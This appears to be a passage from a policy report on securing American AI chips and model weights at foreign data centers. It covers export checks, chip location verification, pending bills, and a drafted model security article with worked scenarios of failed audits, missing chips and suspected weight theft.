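An on-site inspection can combine the other checks and also test the guards. The main obstacle is legal, because inspectors need a right to enter. Reciprocity could also be awkward, since a host might ask to inspect American data centers, some of which hold the most valuable models in the world. The United States could offer access to a comparable commercial site, but it would be unwise to propose inspections abroad before deciding what it would allow at home.

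#### BIS end-use checks

BIS already visits foreign companies, before it grants a license or after shipment, to check that they are suitable recipients or that exported goods are where they should be. These checks suit chips well because an officer can compare the equipment with the export records. They are less suited to judging physical protection, because an export control officer may notice an unlocked door but would not normally run a mock attack. BIS also had only about a dozen such officers abroad in 2024.

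The checks need the host government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, if the government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin to place the company on its Unverified List, which restricts what the company can receive. After another 60 days, BIS can begin to move the company to the Entity List, which carries much stricter license requirements. Nuclear visits have no such timetable. The policy penalizes a company for its government's decision, but a company that needs American chips has good reason to press its government to allow the check.

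#### Chips that report their location

Location checks rely on the fact that signals cannot travel faster than light. In ordinary optical fiber, they cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Dubai sends a chip a random number and receives the signed answer 2 milliseconds later. The signals can have traveled at most 400 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner.

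The area within 200 kilometers of Dubai includes part of the Iranian coast, so a verifier would need a faster response or several trusted servers in different places to be sure the chip was still in the UAE. Even then, the result would not show which building the chip was in.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that could report the location of its chips. Such software helps an honest operator prove that its chips have not moved, but a smuggler will not install it. If a chip stops reporting its location, it is also hard to tell whether it has been stolen, broken or switched off.

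Strong protection of model weights can conflict with location checks. RAND's highest security level requires a completely isolated network, but a chip that reports its location has to exchange messages with something outside that network. A verifier could put a trusted device inside the building and bring the results out by hand. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had moved the device along with the chips.

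Tamper detection for AI servers is further from routine use. Banks have long used small security modules that erase their keys when someone opens them. An AI server is larger, runs hot and needs frequent repairs, so a casing that destroyed the keys at every disturbance would cause expensive false alarms.

Hosts may distrust both kinds of hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged hidden access and tracking functions in its H20 chips, which the company denied. Other governments might worry that a foreign supplier could extend a location check into a remote off switch. Publishing the code and limiting the message to a signed answer would address part of this concern.

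#### Copied weights

None of these checks can prove that nobody has copied the weights, because copying leaves the chips and the original files in place. An auditor might find an unusual transfer in the network logs, but a capable thief could have altered the logs or carried a copy out on a drive.

For model weights, inspectors have to check the conditions that make copying difficult. They can measure how fast data can leave the site, examine who can approve access to the weights, and try to remove a harmless test file of the same size. The site fails if the file gets out, but if the attempt is blocked, that shows only that one method did not work on one day. This is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than weighing a container of plutonium and finding nothing missing.

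### The Chip Security Act and similar bills

American law does not yet settle how much compliance checking should be built into chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips have location verification before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also study further security features, which Commerce could later require.

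Congress had not enacted the bill by the start of 2026. If it does not become law by January 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again, so a drafter should check its final status before relying on it.

Supporters can argue that a universal requirement would reach smugglers who ignore optional software. The practical objection is that 180 days is short for a security feature that must work in many countries and resist skilled attackers. Even if the feature worked, BIS would learn roughly where a chip was but not how it was guarded.

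The other chip bills introduced since 2025 do even less for physical protection. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations, and their reports could expose an operator that deceives its auditors. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over customers in countries of concern, but Congress left it out of the defense act it passed in December 2025. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review certain chip sales to China and other adversaries.

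### When a data center fails a check

The remedies used for nuclear material would work unevenly for chips and model weights. Advice should be enough for an honest operator with a careless guard company. A supplier would seldom need to pay for upgrades, since the owner of thousands of expensive chips can usually afford better physical security, but it might reasonably help a poorer host country train its police.

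Removing chips is physically simple. The 625 servers in the earlier example weigh about 81 tonnes, which a few trucks could carry, and they need no special disposal site. The difficulty is that the chips may belong to a local company or its lenders, who would expect compensation. A cheaper first step would be to disconnect some of the chips until the operator made the repairs.

For model weights, the supplier would want the developer to immediately withdraw the decryption keys and delete the copy at the site. This would protect a model that had not yet been stolen, but it would interrupt service to the site's customers. It would not stop a thief who already had a decrypted copy from using it.

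Withholding future deliveries would probably be most effective while a host was still building. If a campus received its chips in five phases, the supplier would have four chances to inspect the previous phase before shipping the next. After the last delivery, the supplier would have to rely on software support, spare parts and the host's wish for newer chips for leverage.

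## Drafting a binding security article for an AI agreement

The published proposals closest to a 123 agreement for AI deal mostly with who should receive chips and how to keep them from China, so a drafter would have to write most of the physical security terms.

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a paper for a Georgetown University research center, proposes three layers. The top layer is a standard agreement between governments, with special provisions for particular countries. It could limit the location and computing power of sites. The middle layer is a common American authorization for data centers. Chavez suggested Data Center VEU status for this, but BIS has since abolished it. The bottom layer consists of contracts between companies that put the conditions into daily practice. The paper does not specify guards, barriers or a response time for any layer.

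Belfield would deny advanced chips to states without a certified system of AI regulation. Companies would have to tell their governments how they protect model weights, physically and electronically, and the rules would become stricter over time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with audits of information security. The treaty would apply to developing models above a threshold of training computation, so it poorly suits a foreign site that only runs finished models.

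Proposals for the Gulf are closer to the present problem. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) calls for a formal "AI Compact or Framework Agreement" that would exchange American chips and talent for Gulf energy and capital. The New Lines Institute (2026) proposes tiered chip security rules for the United States and the UAE to prevent diversion. The American Security Project wants Gulf partners to follow American cybersecurity standards and report their security measures.

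### Choosing the instrument

An agreement between governments can cover matters that no company controls, such as police response, background checks and the conduct of the host government's agencies. The host's promise can also remain binding after the data center is sold or American export rules change.

The main drawback is that negotiations take time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that hasty Gulf deals could give control of a strategic technology to countries whose interests only partly match American ones, and noted that governments might leave some terms for later. Postponing the security terms is a bad choice because the supplier loses much of its leverage once the chips arrive. No American statute requires a security article in an AI agreement, as Section 123 does for nuclear cooperation, so an administration in a hurry could omit it.

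License conditions can respond to a new way of stealing weights much faster than a treaty could. BIS filed its latest chip rule on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can also impose a license requirement by informing one company that particular items present an unacceptable risk, according to the National Law Review.

But a host may doubt that conditions that change so quickly are really about security. When American officials considered worldwide chip licenses, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration security official, told The American Bazaar that the government might intend to use them as leverage over allies. American policy can also shift when agencies disagree. BIS said the November rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale took this as a sign of a split in the government.

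Others would rely on American companies to operate the sites. An American operator can cut off a customer or erase a server without asking the host, and American courts can punish it if it breaks export law. Under the Microsoft–G42 arrangement, Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's buildings. But according to Chavez, the assurance agreement seems to apply only to systems that Microsoft operates, so G42's other AI projects would fall outside it. The Emirati side also still controls the buildings. LCRS Politica's *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* adds that even sales restricted to American companies could push every developer to build in the Gulf to keep up with rivals. More foreign sites would then hold closed weights.

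The case for light terms is that a buyer who finds American conditions too burdensome may turn to China. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" packages, which Huawei and Alibaba market to less technically sophisticated customers as combining chips, cloud services and trained models. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, warns that heavy restrictions may alienate allies and encourage a supply chain beyond American control. On this view, a moderately secure American data center is better for the United States than a Chinese one it cannot inspect.

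LCRS Politica replies that Washington can bargain hard because China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own market. That may change during the life of an agreement. A better answer is that buyers probably mind delay more than guards and audits. Chavez estimates that the Stargate UAE project could cost about $14.4 billion. If $10 billion of that paid for equipment with a five-year life, leaving it idle for three months would waste about $500 million. Even an expensive program of guards and audits, at $50 million a year, would take ten years to cost that much. A supplier worried about Chinese competition should therefore promise quick decisions before it offers weaker security.

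These approaches can work together. The agreement can set the duties, and export licenses can help enforce them. An American company can operate the most sensitive data halls, and sites without secret model weights can have less strict terms.

### Sites and assets

The article could apply to a list of named sites, to every site above a certain size, or to any site that holds sensitive weights. A list is clear, but the parties would have to keep it updated. A size threshold applies automatically but misses a small office with one valuable model. The safest choice is to cover any site that exceeds the size threshold or holds sensitive weights. For the threshold, the parties could use BIS's figure of 12 million TPP or choose a higher one.

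Sites can also grow after approval. Chavez describes how an operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand at a time until the campus no longer resembles the one American officials approved. If the agreement required a new review only for additions of 5,000 chips or more, an operator could add 4,000 six times and reach 124,000 without a review. If it instead required a review whenever the total number of chips had grown by 10 percent since the last approval, the third addition would trigger one.

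The supplier state should make the final decision on which weights are sensitive, before the weights arrive. The developer knows the model best, but it has a commercial reason to call the model ordinary. The host can forbid operators from loading designated weights without approval. But because BIS dropped its control on weights, the United States would need a new rule, or a term in the developer's contract, to learn of the transfer in time.

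Modified copies need the same protection as the original, since a few days of further training do not make a stolen model harmless. The supplier can leave the weights of the host's own models to the host, because a government that trains a national model on American chips is unlikely to let a foreign government grade it.

### The host and the operator

The agreement should bind the state, because an agreement with the operator alone would not cover the police. The state would then impose matching duties on the operator through its own law. Since new legislation may take years, the operator should also sign an undertaking that the supplier can enforce directly. Otherwise, the supplier would have to raise technical problems, such as a badly configured server, with the state's foreign ministry.

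If several companies share a data center, the undertaking should name one company responsible for each hall, because otherwise each could blame the others after a theft.

The host's most unusual promise would be not to interfere with the site. Luxembourg made a similar promise in a 2017 agreement to host backup servers for Estonian government records, and it treats the premises as inviolable, much like an embassy. But a commercial campus may serve thousands of local customers, and no host is likely to give up the power to investigate crimes there. The article can let a court order a search but forbid it to order the decryption of closed weights.

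A promise may not restrain a government that has decided to seize the campus. The developer should therefore keep the decryption keys outside the country and release them only for short periods. If contact stopped, the stored weights would become unreadable, although weights in use would still be exposed.

The supplier might also want to be able to lock the chips remotely. The host can reasonably object that its hospitals or ministries may depend on the chips, and that a foreign government should not be able to switch them off. One compromise is to use remote keys for closed weights but install no remote lock on chips that run the host's own services.

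Partners have a similar worry about their data, and Egan recommends technical privacy protections to address it. In the security article, the supplier can promise that its inspectors will not examine customers' data.

### The outside standard

A nuclear agreement can refer to INFCIRC/225, but AI has no equivalent document that covers the state, the building and the computers together. The American standards and RAND's levels each cover some of this, as does ISO/IEC 22237, an international standard for data center buildings with a part on physical security. NIST also proposed in 2025 to adapt its catalog of security controls to AI systems.

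| Candidate | What it offers | What a drafter must add |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Detailed computer controls and accredited assessors | Police response; a description of the attacker |
| RAND's SL4 | A clear aim for protecting weights from states | Exact tests; rules for chips and sabotage |
| Draft SL5 standard | Strict requirements for buildings and staff | A final text; approval by governments |
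| ISO/IEC 22237 | An international basis for secure building design | Armed response; protection of weights |
| NIST's AI controls | Computer security adapted to AI | Guards, barriers and police response |

For now, the best solution is a technical schedule attached to the agreement. It can require FedRAMP High for the computers, use SL4 to describe the attacker the weights must be protected against, and set its own figures for barriers and response. Egan recommends that the United States work with standard-setting bodies on data center security. If those bodies produce a suitable international standard, the parties can add it to the schedule without renegotiating the agreement, and a host may accept it more readily than an American one.

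The host may ask whether the developer meets the same standard at home. If it does not, strict protection abroad achieves little, because a thief will go after the less secure copy. The developer should therefore show that its own copies meet the required grade before it sends any abroad. If no developer can do so, the parties should postpone the transfer or openly agree on a lower grade, with a date for reaching the higher one. A clause that the supplier will ask no more of the host than it requires of comparable American sites would be a worse answer, because it could bring the foreign site down to a poor domestic level.

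### Revisions

Nuclear agreements either require both governments to accept each new edition of a security standard or let new editions apply automatically. Waiting for acceptance can leave an old standard in force for years, but few host countries would accept automatic changes to a binding obligation. An AI agreement could instead let new editions take effect unless either government objects.

Thresholds for training computation in proposed AI treaties would go out of date as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for states to meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and another to revise it as often as every couple of months. They also note that the EU's AI Act delegates revision to an agency.

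A right to object within a fixed period is probably the best compromise for security measures. If neither party objects within 90 days, the new edition becomes binding. If one objects, the old edition stays in force, but the supplier may hold back new chips and weights until the two parties settle the matter. A change that requires construction needs a longer deadline than a software update.

A joint committee of the two governments can do the routine work. The Microsoft–G42 agreement has a compliance committee that is supposed to meet quarterly, which seems a reasonable interval for governments too.

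### Inspectors and secret plans

Inspection terms can range from visits by invitation to a permanent presence at the gates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates two methods as highly feasible: counting chips by their identifiers, which inspectors could start within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that passes through a data center's entrances, which could take up to two years. The START nuclear arms treaty provides a model for the second method.

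A permanent presence would make sense at a very large campus, but many hosts would resist it. A right to several visits a year at one day's notice is more realistic. According to Chavez, export licenses for the UAE and Saudi Arabia were expected to include American inspection rights, which suggests that hosts may accept such terms in return for chips. Published documents do not show whether the final licenses included those rights.

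Security plans have to stay secret, but this can hide the fact that no plan exists. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the possibility of publishing the security requirements for G42 and Humain as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Governments can publish the security duties and the name of the standard without revealing where the cameras are. Inspectors can read the site plan on the premises without taking a copy.

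The supplier also needs enough staff to use its inspection rights, since a right to six visits a year is worth little if it can staff only one. Chavez recommends placing AI specialists at important American embassies. The American Security Project supported the Commerce Department's request to raise the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 budget from $171 million to $303 million.

### Reports, repairs and penalties

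The operator should report an incident to both governments at the same time. If the report goes through the host government first, an embarrassed ministry can delay it. The operator should have to report as soon as it reasonably suspects an incident, since proof that someone copied weights may never appear. The article should also protect an operator that reports promptly and turns out to be wrong, because otherwise its lawyers will advise it to wait.

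Deadlines for repairs should depend on how long the work takes. An operator can cancel an old password in minutes but may need months to replace a wall. Temporary measures, such as extra guards, can protect the site until the work is finished.

Chavez points out that revoking licenses is expensive and politically difficult, and happens only after the damage is done. A supplier with no milder penalty may do nothing about an ordinary security failure. The security article should therefore allow smaller steps, such as delaying a delivery or disconnecting some chips. Model weights should not stay exposed while arbitrators decide who pays.

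### A model article

Suppose a campus holds 100,000 accelerators, about the number expected in the first phase of Stargate UAE. Halls 1 to 3 contain 80,000 and run only published models. Hall 4 contains 20,000 and runs an American developer's closed frontier model. The article might read:

1. *Scope.* This Article applies to all accelerators on the Campus and to Protected Weights. Protected Weights are unpublished model weights, and modified copies of them, that the Supplier State has designated in writing. The Operator shall load them only in a hall that both Parties have approved for that purpose.
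2. *Host State.* The Host State shall require the Operator by law to comply with this Article and the Schedule. It shall provide the response force and background checks that the Schedule requires. It shall not seize accelerators, copy Protected Weights or compel anyone to disclose them, and shall prevent its agencies from doing so. A court may order a search for evidence of a crime, but not the decryption of Protected Weights.
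3. *Standard.* The Operator shall protect each hall at the grade in the Schedule. It may substitute another measure once the Joint Committee has accepted it as equivalent.
4. *Revision.* A new edition of a standard named in the Schedule binds the Parties 90 days after publication unless one of them objects in writing. While an objection stands, the Supplier State may withhold further accelerators and approvals for Protected Weights.
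5. *Access.* Inspectors from the Supplier State may enter any hall on 24 hours' notice up to six times a year, and immediately after a report under paragraph 6. They may test accelerators, hold response exercises and read security plans on site. They shall not copy the plans or examine customers' data.
6. *Reports.* The Operator shall notify both Parties within 24 hours if it cannot locate an accelerator, and within one hour if it has reason to suspect that someone has copied Protected Weights. A report in good faith is not a breach.
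7. *Correction.* Whoever is responsible for a failure shall put temporary protection in place within 24 hours of learning of it. They shall correct failures of procedure within 30 days, of equipment within 90 days, and of construction within 180 days.
8. *Consequences.* If anyone misses a deadline, the Supplier State may withhold deliveries and require the Operator to disconnect accelerators in proportion to the failure. It may require the removal of Protected Weights at any time, but shall give reasons within 30 days. If the Host State seizes accelerators or Protected Weights, the Supplier State may require the return of all accelerators. Arbitrators shall decide any compensation, but a dispute does not suspend these measures.
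9. *Duration.* These duties continue while the accelerators or Protected Weights remain in the Host State, even if this Agreement ends or export law no longer requires a license.

The Schedule contains the details that the parties expect to change. These are its main entries:

| | Halls 1–3 | Hall 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Medium | High |
| Response force arrives after the first alarm | Within 15 minutes | Within 8 minutes |
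| Delay that barriers must provide after the first alarm | 20 minutes before thieves can leave with a server | 12 minutes before an intruder can reach a rack |
| Searches | Vehicles and packages at the exit | Also people, in both directions; no personal devices |
| Staff | Background checks | Also work in pairs near the servers |
| Data leaving the hall | Ordinary monitoring | Hardware limit on every connection except the customer API |

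The delay for Hall 4 ends at the rack because the barriers there must also stop saboteurs.

The customer API must be exempt from the bandwidth limit because a limit low enough to stop theft would also stop the service. A million simultaneous users would receive about 200 megabytes of text a second, and the same flow could carry out a one-terabyte model in 83 minutes. The Schedule limits all other connections to a combined 64 kilobytes a second, the rate that the six-month rule of 2025 implied for a model of this size. The operator must separately check that the API sends only answers to customers.

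#### A failed audit

Inspectors stage a test alarm at Hall 4, and the police arrive after 14 minutes. The barriers delay an intruder for the required 12 minutes, so a saboteur would have had 2 minutes at the racks. The inspectors also find that two former technicians still have working entry badges.

The operator cancels the badges that day and has 30 days to fix the procedure that left them active. The host is responsible for the slow response. Within 24 hours, it stations an armed team on the campus, which meets the 8-minute limit while the team is there. The host then has up to 180 days to build a closer police post.

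The operator may prefer to install stronger inner doors that add 4 minutes of delay. The barriers would then hold for 16 minutes, 2 more than the police need. This substitute is reasonable, but it does not count until the Joint Committee accepts it. Without that rule, the host could declare its existing doors good enough, and the dispute might never end.

Suppose the host withdraws the armed team after a month to save money and never builds the post. All 100,000 accelerators have arrived, so the supplier has no delivery to withhold, but it can require the removal of the closed weights from Hall 4. Removing them ends the danger to the weights. The hall then needs only Medium protection, and a 14-minute response is within the 15-minute limit. The operator loses a valuable customer through the host's fault, so its contract with the host should let it claim that loss.

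#### Missing chips

The campus has 12,500 servers, each with eight accelerators. Forty of the servers, with 320 accelerators, have been offline for three weeks. The operator's records list them as "in repair", but the repair room is empty.

The operator is in breach because it did not report the loss within 24 hours. Under paragraph 6, the duty to report begins when the operator cannot locate an accelerator, which avoids an argument about when it discovered a theft. Thefts are easy to hide among repairs. If 5 percent of the accelerators fail each year, about 14 a day leave their racks for legitimate reasons. Belfield's proposal for chips starts with unique identifiers and a registry, then adds random audits and records of who holds each chip. For this campus, those records should track every accelerator to the repair company and back.

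An inspection might easily have missed the loss. If thieves had left empty cases in the racks, a random test of 45 servers would have had a 13 percent chance of finding one. For a 95 percent chance, inspectors would need to test about 900 servers. At two minutes each, that is 30 hours of work, or 6 hours for a team of five. The supplier should plan for inspections of that size.

After the report, inspectors count the rest of the stock and the host's police look for the servers. The supplier gives the serial numbers to customs services and to the manufacturer, which can refuse to repair them. The missing accelerators are 0.32 percent of the total, so closing the campus would be disproportionate, and it is more sensible to hold the next delivery until the operator corrects its records. If the police find that the operator's managers sold the servers and the host refuses to prosecute, the supplier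 can keep withholding deliveries. It cannot demand the remaining accelerators back, because paragraph 8 allows that only if the state seizes them. A drafter who wants a stronger response when a host tolerates smuggling should add one to the article.

#### Suspected copying of weights

At 2 a.m. an engineer at Hall 4 notices that a maintenance connection has sent out 600 gigabytes overnight. The connection's hardware limit has failed. The closed model takes up one terabyte, but a thief could have compressed it to half that size, so a complete copy may have left the site.

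The operator notifies both governments by 3 a.m. and tells the developer, which withdraws the keys. Hall 4 stops serving the model. The operator cuts the connection but preserves the logs and equipment for the inspectors, who may enter immediately.

Two weeks later the evidence is inconclusive. The data was encrypted, and the engineer whose account sent it says someone stole his password. The host wants the service restored because nobody has proved a theft. The supplier suspects the host's intelligence service and does not trust the police investigation.

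Paragraph 8 lets the supplier keep the weights out of the data center without proving who took them. The supplier must explain its decision within 30 days, and arbitrators may award compensation if it used the incident as a pretext, but they cannot order the developer to send the weights back. Before sending them back voluntarily, the developer should require a new hardware limit, an independent review of every connection, and a test in which an attempt to remove a harmless file fails.

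An innocent host loses the service for weeks because of somebody else's crime. Hosts will dislike this term more than any other, and a supplier may have to offer a fixed payment for interruptions caused by false alarms. Meanwhile, the developer should plan as if somebody else has the model.
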